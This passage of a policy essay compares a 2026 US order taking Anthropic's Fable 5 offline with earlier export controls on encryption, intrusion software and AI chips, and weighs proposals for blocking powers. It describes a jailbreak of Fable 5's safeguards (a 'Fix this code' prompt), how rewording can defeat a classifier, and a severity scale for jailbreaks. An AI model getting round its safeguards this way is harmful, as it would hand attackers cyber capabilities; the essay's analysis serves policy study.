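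The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States, where they did not apply. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a second, stronger version for the home market cost extra and showed foreign customers that theirs was weaker, so companies had good reason to sell everyone the weak version.

Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who fought the controls in court, writes on the cr.yp.to blog (2024) that 95 per cent of connections using SSL, then the standard protection for web traffic, were limited to 512-bit RSA in the late 1990s. RSA needs much longer keys than some other types of encryption, and 512 bits was weak. Online shopping boomed anyway, with Amazon's revenue growing from under $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999. But the controls weakened security, and the damage outlasted them. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could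 still trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys, which took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing to break.

Diffie and Landau conclude that export controls on encryption "succeeded for forty" of their fifty years, judging by how little encryption people used. The amount of intelligence the NSA gained as a result is secret, so outsiders can't weigh that benefit against the harm the controls did.

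### PGP and the printed book

In June 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann published Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A Senate bill had urged manufacturers to give the government access to people's messages, and he wanted the public to have strong encryption before it became illegal. PGP soon turned up in London and Moscow, according to Reason's *Code Blues* (1994). Customs agents first visited Zimmermann in February 1993, 20 months after he published it.

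The *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* describes a three-year criminal investigation during which agents questioned Zimmermann at Dulles airport and refused him a lawyer. Prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996, as IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reported, but they conceded nothing about the law. McCullagh (1996) quotes the prosecutor, William Keane, warning people not to conclude that "the Internet is now free for export".

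By then MIT Press had published PGP's entire source code as a $55 book, in a typeface that scanners could read. A buyer abroad could scan the pages and compile the code into a working program. The publisher had asked the State Department to confirm that the book was exempt from export controls, and released it after getting no reply. In another case, officials had treated encryption code as public information in a book but as a munition on a floppy disk. Zimmermann (1995) wrote in *Author's preface to the book* that the investigation had probably helped PGP spread by making it famous.

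### Code as speech

As a doctoral student, Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. It was much smaller than PGP, with source code that filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, a plain-English version of it, or the academic paper that described it, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper. He sued in February 1995.

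In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in California, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the First Amendment protects source code because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another, much as economists use graphs. Requiring a licence for protected speech is a "prior restraint", because the government can stop people before they speak, and American courts rarely accept one without strict safeguards. The encryption rules lacked such safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They faced no deadline once they had referred an application to the president, and no court could review the final decision.

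The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine. The majority replied that a practical function does not remove the protection expression would otherwise have. Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who send each other encryption code want to encrypt things rather than discuss cryptography. He was probably right about most users, but Bernstein plainly wanted to discuss cryptography.

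The Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) gave the government more freedom to restrict code. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but held that judges should consider the code's function when assessing a restriction, and that national security can outweigh speech. The government would still have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way".

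Neither decision settled the law. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that Bernstein tried again under the new rules and lost in 2003 because he no longer had standing to sue. The Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to the trial court.

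Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the amendment probably covers the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They argue this partly on the ground that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code, the form that computers execute, but the court expressly left that question open. Their conclusion is still plausible, because the majority cared about whether people read the code, and nobody reads weights to learn an idea. Printed at two characters per weight and 5,000 characters per page, Kimi K3's weights would fill more than a billion pages.

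If a court had treated the June order as a restriction on speech because people read a hosted model's answers, the test in *Junger* would have required Commerce to show that withdrawing Fable 5 reduced the danger directly and materially. That is difficult to show if GPT-5.5 gives the same help, so substitute models would have been important evidence.

The encryption rules also set an awkward precedent for Commerce on the meaning of "export". To control encryption software posted online, the government wrote a special definition that covered making the software available abroad over the internet. It wrote no such definition for hosted models before sending the June letter.

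### Why the encryption rules loosened

On 16 September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would drop most of the controls. The Ninth Circuit had ruled four months earlier, but Diffie and Landau emphasise other pressures. Businesses needed encryption for online commerce. Open-source programmers were scattered around the world, so there was often no single company to regulate, and foreigners could easily add encryption to open-source systems exported without it. A bill to loosen the rules had passed five House committees, and Gore wanted Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. European governments were also moving away from American policy after learning how widely the United States was intercepting commercial communications.

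*Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), took effect on 14 January 2000. The new rules let companies sell encryption of any strength to private customers in most countries, usually after a technical review. Anyone could post freely available source code online after emailing the government its web address. Many sales to foreign governments still required a licence, as did exports to seven countries that the US government accused of supporting terrorism.

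Commerce now sorted encryption mainly by customer instead of by strength. Strength had never been a good test, because encryption that can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can protect a military secret equally well. Lutnick's partial relief for Mythos 5 on 26 June likewise depended on who the users were rather than on what the model could do.

### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of more than 40 countries that coordinate their export controls. In December 2013 it added "intrusion software" to its control list, meaning programs that get past a device's defences to extract data or take control. France and Britain had proposed the controls out of concern for human rights, as EFF (2015) and other groups explained in joint comments to BIS. Companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

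The controls cover the systems and software for creating, operating and delivering spyware, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the first American draft of the rules. They do not cover the spyware on a victim's phone, because a victim who crossed a border with the phone would then be an exporter. The American draft would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, as Arent Fox's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items* notes.

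Security researchers objected that defenders need the same tools as attackers. Bratus (2015), a researcher at Dartmouth College, called the wording overbroad and vague and expected it to damage American cyber-defence companies. EFF warned that BIS could read it to cover vulnerability reporting and fuzzing, in which a tester feeds a program odd inputs to see whether it breaks. Britain's version did not affect vulnerability reporting or fuzzing.

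In *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), Privacy International replied that the controls placed no restrictions on researching, developing or selling exploits. Yet in its comments to BIS, it asked for a clearer draft that took account of who would use a tool and for what purpose. Privacy International campaigns against spyware, so its request for a redraft suggests that the drafting, rather than the aim of controlling spyware, was probably at fault.

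BIS dropped its draft rule on intrusion software. In 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the controls. In October 2021, almost eight years after the 2013 agreement, BIS published a narrower rule to put it into practice. The rule includes a licence exception that lets companies export most of these tools to most countries without a licence. It is stricter about government customers in countries of concern, and the exception does not apply if the seller has reason to know that someone will use the tool to break into systems without permission.

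There is little evidence that the spyware trade shrank. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, counted at least 74 governments that bought spyware or digital forensics tools from private companies between 2011 and 2023. That count starts before the controls and does not measure how many sales they prevented. A licence requirement restrains a company only if its government is willing to refuse licences. Greece licensed the export of the Predator spyware to Madagascar. Israel, which is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement but has its own licensing system, approved sales of NSO Group's Pegasus to governments that used it against journalists.

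Action against individual companies seems to have had more effect. Germany's FinFisher became insolvent in 2022 while prosecutors were investigating it for exporting spyware without a licence. The United States put NSO on its Entity List in November 2021, and the credit rating agency Moody's soon warned that the company might default. Other companies could still sell similar products.

### Chips

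In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Someone who steals a chip's design still needs a factory that can make it. Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory available as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia a lead in total computing power of roughly 200 to 1 in 2026 and 100 to 1 in 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its own 2028 supply of memory, it would still produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

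The gap also shows in the data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, according to a comparison Epoch AI published the same day. The world's largest AI data centre was about Horinger's size in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's list of record holders, so Horinger is some 27 months behind. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would put it roughly three years behind.

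A comparison of two sites does not measure the gap between the two countries. The controls did not create that whole gap, since Chinese chipmaking was well behind before 2022, but they do seem to keep it from closing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

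Some chips are smuggled past export controls, though the scale is uncertain. PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026) reported that Huang now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how companies are getting round the controls unless it requires sellers to identify their customers.

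But smugglers have to bring in every chip, whereas one smuggled copy of PGP could be duplicated for a whole country. They would need more than a million H100s to bring Horinger up to the size of Colossus 2. Nvidia's standard servers hold eight chips and weigh about 130 kilograms each, so the servers would weigh about 17,500 tonnes in total.

The controls have also pushed Chinese developers towards domestic hardware, which slowed them down at first. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still ran most of its traffic on Western hardware. By December 2026, DeepSeek was saying that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

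Training a model is harder than running one because it requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, but predicts that developers will train on them, at extra cost, when they can't get Western ones. Some may already do so on a large scale. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

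American companies have lost sales. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to comply with the earlier limits, but in one quarter of 2025 it sold none in China and its H20 revenue fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The same article reports a Huawei executive's claim that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American restrictions. The claim is becoming more believable for everyday use of a small model like V4.1 Flash, but Horinger's size makes it hard to accept for the largest training runs.

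### How well the comparisons fit a hosted model

The argument from PGP is that software always leaks, so controls burden honest companies and stop nobody else. This argument is strong for open-weight models, which people can copy as freely as PGP. It does not apply in the same way to Fable 5, because Anthropic could take the model offline and did so in under five hours. Customs had no way to switch off PGP when its agents visited Zimmermann.

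Fable 5 has more in common with a 1997 web browser than with PGP, an encryption program that anyone determined enough could download. An identifiable company made the browser and could change it, and most people used whatever encryption came with it. Controls on such products worked for years, even though PGP was available.

The encryption controls worked partly because they suited the NSA's goal of listening to much of the world's traffic. The agency benefited if most people used weak encryption, and Diffie and Landau point out that the few strongly encrypted messages then stand out. It could tolerate missing a few thousand PGP users. An official who fears an attack on a hospital or a power company, however, has to worry about the few people who will go to the trouble of finding a substitute.

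Switching off a model also does not stop someone from building another. A good programmer could write an encryption program from published research in weeks, while China has spent many years and enormous sums on chipmaking and still trails. A frontier model falls between the two in difficulty, since open-weight developers have typically needed months and a great many chips to match one. A recall should therefore cause a longer delay than the encryption rules did against a determined user, but a far shorter one than the chip controls have.

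The dispute over intrusion software is the best guide to what would happen if officials tried to control a capability instead of a product. They would have to define harmful help with hacking in a way that excludes a defender's ordinary work. The two can be very similar, since the Amazon technique, by Anthropic's account, consisted of asking a model to read code and fix its flaws. Lutnick avoided having to write such a definition by naming two models.

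Chip controls apply before anyone has trained a model. They slow down all of a country's AI development, harmless or not, and officials can't use them to respond to an emergency like the one they saw in June. A lag in hardware also doesn't lead to an equal lag in models. The Horinger site is 27 months behind the largest American one, but the best Chinese open-weight models are perhaps six months behind the frontier. Their developers can rent chips abroad, train more efficiently and learn from American models' answers.

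## The case for and against stronger powers

When Commerce lifted the June order, Fable 5 had the same underlying model as before and a stricter filter. Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but a persistent attacker can keep rewording a request. If one attempt in 100 got through and the attempts were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. But 100 such requests from one account are fairly easy to notice, and by Anthropic's account the technique only gave access to routine defensive work. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging than the earlier filter did.

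### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic made four commitments to the government on 30 June. It would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its staff working beside the testers. It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and show them its threat reports before publication. It would set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and it would help write a voluntary testing standard for the whole industry.

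According to DW, Lutnick's letter said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to cooperate on protocols for these two models and future ones, and to report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, writing for Reuters, quote the letter's warning that Commerce might reimpose the licence requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". That warning makes the company's promises work much like the conditions of a licence.

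Some of this was already happening. Anthropic says the commitments partly reflect nearly two years of joint testing. CEPA, a think tank, notes that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, so early access did not prevent the June dispute. A formal channel for reporting jailbreaks might have helped more, since the Amazon finding reached the Treasury Secretary through a chief executive's phone call.

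The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the two sides negotiated in private, whereas BIS publishes explanations for many of its restrictions. Other developers can't learn from the settlement what would keep their own models online.

### A scale for jailbreaks

In June the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The table applies the proposal's four criteria to the Amazon technique, which Kahn (2026) reported amounted to the words "Fix this code".

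| Criterion | What earns a high score | The Amazon technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It speeds up even experts, beyond what existing tools can do | Low, if Anthropic's tests of other models are right |
| Breadth | It works for many different offensive tasks | Low, by Anthropic's account |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on a single prompt, or on the first or second try | High for the prompt, though an attack would take more work |
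| Discoverability | It is widely known and available online | High from 15 June, when Kahn's article appeared |

The June proposal did not specify how to combine the scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, this technique might score 1, 1, 5 and 5. Averaging the scores gives 3, the middle of the scale, but multiplying them gives 25 out of a possible 625, which is close to harmless. Multiplication seems better here, because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new does not become dangerous just because it is easy to find.

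Under the first criterion, a jailbreak becomes less severe once a competitor launches an equally capable model. That is a fair measure of what a single jailbreak adds. But if every developer's jailbreaks score low because the other developers' models have the same skill, the low scores don't measure how dangerous the skill is.

Anthropic promises to start countermeasures immediately against the most severe class of jailbreak. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to cause devastation in power grids or banking. In June, officials wanted to act well before a jailbreak reached that point.

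### Leverage over companies, and how much safety

Amodei declined to take Fable 5 down on 12 June, but within 18 days Anthropic had accepted closer supervision, so the order worked as pressure. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic had recently filed for a share sale. Investors would worry about a company whose products the government might switch off again.

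The order may also have influenced OpenAI, which received no such letter. On 26 June, OpenAI said it had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners, as Thomas and colleagues report. It might have agreed to this without the order, under the voluntary arrangement of 2 June.

The order's safety benefit is harder to identify. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, and it had completed the same simulated network attack as Mythos Preview, though less often. Foreign Policy in Focus' *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* concludes that the order did little for national security and gave OpenAI an advantage.

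There is much better evidence that the order changed how companies behave than that it made anyone safer. Supporters of the order can answer that a prevented attack leaves no evidence, and that somebody might have been days away from a universal jailbreak. This is possible, but Fable 5 came back on 1 July with the same underlying skill, behind a new filter aimed at one known technique. If the chance of a universal jailbreak justified the shutdown, most of that chance remained after the settlement.

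### What the shutdown cost

More than 100 cybersecurity leaders protested in an open letter. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a researcher, apparently Katie Moussouris, who had reviewed the Amazon findings and called the shutdown "an own goal" for national defence. According to Kahn, Moussouris argued that Fable 5 was more useful to defenders than the technique was to attackers.

The Glasswing partners went two weeks without Mythos 5. Other security teams probably lost less than the letter implies, because Fable 5 was already sending Opus 4.8 most requests to find vulnerabilities. The settlement may have hindered those teams more than the shutdown did, because the new classifier blocks a kind of request that Moussouris considers ordinary defensive work.

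Allied governments can lose access quickly. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June were all American. Chatham House adds that such restrictions shut out foreign AI safety institutes, which weakens the evidence governments need in a shared crisis.

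RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* predicts that the episode will push other countries towards models that Washington cannot switch off. It cites a European Commission package on technological sovereignty and a British coalition, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei is marketing DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America.

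These examples show a trend that probably began before the June order. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February, and the British coalition could hardly have formed in a few days. The order gave supporters of such projects a good argument that they will be able to use for years. It is still unclear whether the order changed many purchasing decisions.

The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from Fable 5 until 30 June, while the company was trying to repair its safeguards. How much this slowed the repair is not public.

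Companies that build on AI models now have to plan for a sudden loss of service. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, a note from the law firm Spencer Fane, advises clients to revise their force majeure clauses, which excuse a party from performing a contract when something beyond its control prevents it. It warns that most AI contracts deal poorly with the risk of a government order. Other developers face the same uncertainty on a larger scale, because they still don't know what finding about their own models would prompt a government letter.

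### Precaution and buying time

David Sacks supports the order because, he claims, a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards made a cyberweapon available to the public. According to Tom's Hardware (*Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*), he wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

Another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were hardened, which might take a few weeks, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. On this view a patch would not be enough, because the purpose of the lockdown was to give defenders time. Lutnick's 30 June announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, relied instead on BIS's evaluation of diversion risks. Each of the three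 reasons could have led to a different end date.

Precaution makes sense when one possible loss is much worse than the other. Customers can recover from 18 days without a product, whereas an attack on a power grid may kill people. But a shutdown is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of an attack enough to justify its cost. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would cost $10 billion and the shutdown costs $100 million. The shutdown then has to reduce the probability by more than one percentage point. If there is a 3 per cent chance of an attack with Fable 5, and nine in ten of the attackers would switch to another model, the reduction is only 0.3 points and the shutdown is not worth it.

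Sacks's best reply would be that officials cannot know in advance how many attackers would switch to other models, and that few models had Mythos-level skill in June. That supports a short order more than a long one. It does not help the argument about hardening, because the order took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to harden software.

### A blocking power with due process

Two days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei called in an essay for the government to have this kind of power. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that he wanted "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, officials could block a model if the tests showed unacceptable risks. Rozenshtein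 notes that Amodei also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

Amodei's position assumes that a private company should not make the final decision about a danger to the public, and that officials with unlimited power will sometimes misuse it. Rozenshtein reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds, arguing that Congress must supply standards and a process if the federal government means to switch models on and off.

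A statute would also be more likely to survive a court challenge. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit invoked the major questions doctrine, under which American courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. Rasser calls this Legion's most consequential argument, because the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's decision in February to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs.

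The Atlantic Council proposes requiring the executive branch to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model. Committees in both chambers of Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

The June order would probably have failed the first test, because nobody had reported any ongoing harm on 12 June. People who favour precaution will see that as a fault, since the test would make officials wait until someone was harmed. A finding of serious and imminent risk would be a better trigger. The 30-day limit would not have affected the order, which lasted 18 days.

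Defenders of the June order can fairly say that Congress had given the government no such statute, so it used export law instead. That does not explain why Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no details of the danger, which he could have supplied under any law.

### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is now.

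Under the draft, Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case that a model was dangerous, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

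State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk either, and the draft would override state laws on frontier AI. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

Anthropic's experience in June partly explains the draft. A judge with no stake in the company's quarrel with the Pentagon is an obvious protection against the favouritism that Amodei had warned about. Court approval can also be quick, because American judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours in urgent cases.

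Anthropic's draft differs from the July text of the FRONTIER Act mainly in whether a model stays online during a dispute. Under the July text, the Secretary can order a model offline, and the developer then goes to court. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays online until the government wins. Customers lose some weeks of service under the July text if officials are wrong, while Anthropic's draft leaves a dangerous model running if the developer is wrong. The draft protects developers more than due process requires, because Anthropic could have let officials act first for a few days and still kept a judge in the process.

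Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft's language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised a revision.

### A review agency with graded remedies

Rasser thinks the problem in June was that officials could only do nothing or shut the models down. He wants Congress to create an AI security agency with CAISI as its technical core. The agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before launch. If a credible and acute threat appeared later, it would carry out a 72-hour emergency review and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to publish its written decision within 30 days, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

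The remedies would depend on what the agency found. A narrow jailbreak would call for a patch and monitoring. A moderate increase in misuse would mean narrower access and better logging. If a model had a high-risk capability and people could bypass its safeguards, the agency would restrict access temporarily and require repairs. Only an acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order.

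This system would not necessarily have kept Fable 5 online, though Rasser suggests it would have. Anthropic would have described the Amazon finding as a narrow jailbreak that needed only a patch. Officials would have described it as a bypass of the safeguards on a model with a high-risk capability, which justifies temporary restrictions. Since nobody can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, the officials' description could fit every sufficiently capable model. The agency would need a rule for choosing between the two descriptions, and something like Anthropic's severity scale could provide one.

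Critics expect the industry to capture such an agency, or politicians to control it. The Commerce Secretary can currently dismiss CAISI's leaders at will. Rasser would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms and fund it from public money rather than industry fees. He also argues that what happened in June was worse than anything his critics fear, because a competitor's private report led to a shutdown without independent checks. That competitor, Amazon, is also a major investor in Anthropic. Rasser's claim that an agency would carry "strictly less" risk of capture goes too far, because lobbyists would have much more to gain from influencing a body that reviews every frontier launch than from influencing a single improvised letter.

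The agency would also need far more money and staff than CAISI has. Rasser counts roughly 30 employees and about $30 million in total funding since 2024, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year. Rasser defends the 72-hour review by saying the agency would only have to check one specific claim against results it already had from the earlier review. That seems workable for a known technique like Amazon's, but deciding in three days whether worse jailbreaks were likely would be much harder.

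### Limits on government power

The libertarian Cato Institute is most concerned about the danger from officials. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, tests the June order against four principles. People should be able to know the rules that bind them, and to do so before they act. Officials should use only powers they clearly have, and they should treat like cases alike. Frazier finds that the order fell short on all four because the public learned of it from Anthropic, few people had expected it, its legal basis was doubtful, and other companies with strong cyber models received no letters.

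Frazier's last point can support more government action as easily as less, since officials could have treated similar cases the same way by restricting GPT-5.5 as well. He accepts that this follows from his argument, and he wants Congress to pass a framework for AI, so he is closer to Amodei than to someone who opposes all regulation.

Londono (2026), also writing for Cato, warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens expression that the Constitution protects. A government that can switch off a model can threaten a developer whose model gives answers officials dislike. EFF calls export controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse", but accepts that the cyber risks of advanced AI may ultimately justify limited regulation. R Street worries about precedent, since a later administration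 could use the same tool against any company it found inconvenient.

An obvious objection to limiting officials' powers is that if they cannot act, the developer decides alone. Transformer, which harshly criticized the June order, still holds that private companies should not decide which risks society must bear. Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors gain customers by launching early, while most of the harm from a serious attack would fall on other people. Strict limits on officials are easier to defend if someone else can stop a launch that no company has an interest in stopping. Courts could do so, but usually only in a lawsuit brought after someone has been harmed.

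### The model as the wrong target

All these proposals assume that the government should act on particular models. In *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier disputes this. He thinks the danger comes from the general rise in AI capabilities, and that Fable 5 was one more step in that rise.

Schneier attributes much of the difference between models to the harness, the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, splits up a task and decides what to try next. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, programmers built harnesses to get similar results from other models. A company in Prague used a much smaller model and a better harness to reproduce the few cybersecurity abilities of Mythos that outsiders could verify. Improving a harness doesn't require a data centre or huge amounts of data, and an order against Fable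 5 does not affect that work.

Schneier thinks Fable 5 stood out because it worked well without an elaborate harness or expert prompting. That supports the June order slightly more than he allows. When Fable 5 went offline, experts with good harnesses lost little, but amateurs lost a tool that could do what experts had been doing since the previous year. If officials mainly fear large numbers of unskilled attackers, withdrawing the easiest model to use may help for a while.

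Schneier expects other frontier models to catch up within months and open ones within a year, so he does not try to stop capability from spreading. He proposes public funding for open-source models and harnesses that are useful but less powerful. Open projects would let outsiders examine the trade-offs between capability and safety that companies now keep secret. However, anyone can modify an open harness, and a publicly funded one might give attackers a better starting point. His proposal is more convincing as a way to make AI accountable than as a defence against copied skills.

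In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. As an example, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They point out that thresholds based on training computation missed small but capable models such as OpenAI's o1-mini. Laws about models also have to define when a changed model counts as a new one. A law that regulated Anthropic as a company would apply whatever the company called its next product, and it could cover how well Anthropic guarded its secrets and vetted its staff.

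Some writers compare frontier developers to banks. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank runs itself badly, whereas a pill does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A hosted model fits the bank comparison well, because its provider can weaken a filter at any time. Published weights are more like the pill because the developer's later conduct does not affect them, so a regulator would have to influence the company before it publishes.

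Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that copied capabilities are the weak point of this approach. If dangerous skills spread to models well behind the frontier, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". Distillation makes the problem worse, because a developer that trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model might reach a dangerous skill while spending less than the threshold. They consider controls on who may possess or use powerful models, but think these would endanger personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They are more confident about investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure, partly using frontier models.

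In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make such defences central. They regard AI as a transformative technology, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast it transforms society. They want many kinds of protection against its risks and call the most neglected one resilience, a society's ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. A hospital that requires a second login step, keeps offline backups and installs security fixes promptly is harder to harm, whether the attacker uses Fable 5, GLM-5.3 or no AI at all. RUSI similarly warns that attention to frontier models can leave basic weaknesses such as poor authentication and phishing unaddressed.

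Resilience is the only one of the three approaches that works equally well against an original model and a copy. But if organisations change slowly, as its proponents also claim, hospitals and water companies will be slow to improve their defences, while a criminal group can adopt a new model in a day. If a hospital needs 60 days to install a fix, an 18-day recall covers less than a third of the time it is exposed. A longer delay before a dangerous model reaches the public would help more, provided that defenders keep access and use the time, so Kapoor and colleagues have some reason to support occasional restrictions. Resilience also works better against hacking than against a pandemic, because vaccines and hospital beds take much longer to prepare than a software patch.

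### When another country has a substitute

After the June order ended, Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute told Reuters that the United States now seemed to have a process for its own models, but that it was still unclear how it would handle equally dangerous capabilities from China with fewer guardrails. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that Washington should regulate it better at home. Domestic rules can protect Americans from an American company's mistakes, but they don't settle how to handle dangerous capabilities from China.

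A simple example shows why countries find it hard to act together. Suppose two countries each have a hosted model with the same dangerous skill. Recalling its model loses a country 3 units of benefit from using it. Keeping the skill from attackers is worth 5 units to each country, but attackers lose access only if both countries recall their models. Each country therefore gains 2 units if both recall but loses 3 if it acts alone, so each would be willing to recall its model if it trusted the other to do the same.

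Commercial rivalry makes this harder. Suppose a country that keeps its model online also wins customers worth 4 from the one that recalls. It now gets 4 by holding out and only 2 by joining in, so neither country will act without some penalty or compensation. If somebody has already published the weights of a third model with the same skill, even a joint recall achieves nothing and leaves each country 3 worse off, so the countries have to reach an agreement before that happens.

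The June order was a poor start for any such agreement, because Washington consulted no one and cut off its allies along with its adversaries. Rasser proposes that countries first recognise each other's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and finally align their export controls. CAISI already works with a network of ten governments, which he would extend to India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. His plan does not include China, so it could make allied recalls more consistent without affecting a model like GLM-5.3.

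Chatham House suggests that governments share information and set up emergency channels through wider forums, such as the United Nations dialogue on AI governance that opened in July. It concedes that these forums need American participation and that the Trump administration prefers bilateral deals. Schneier is more pessimistic and sees no existing body that could coordinate action on the necessary scale.

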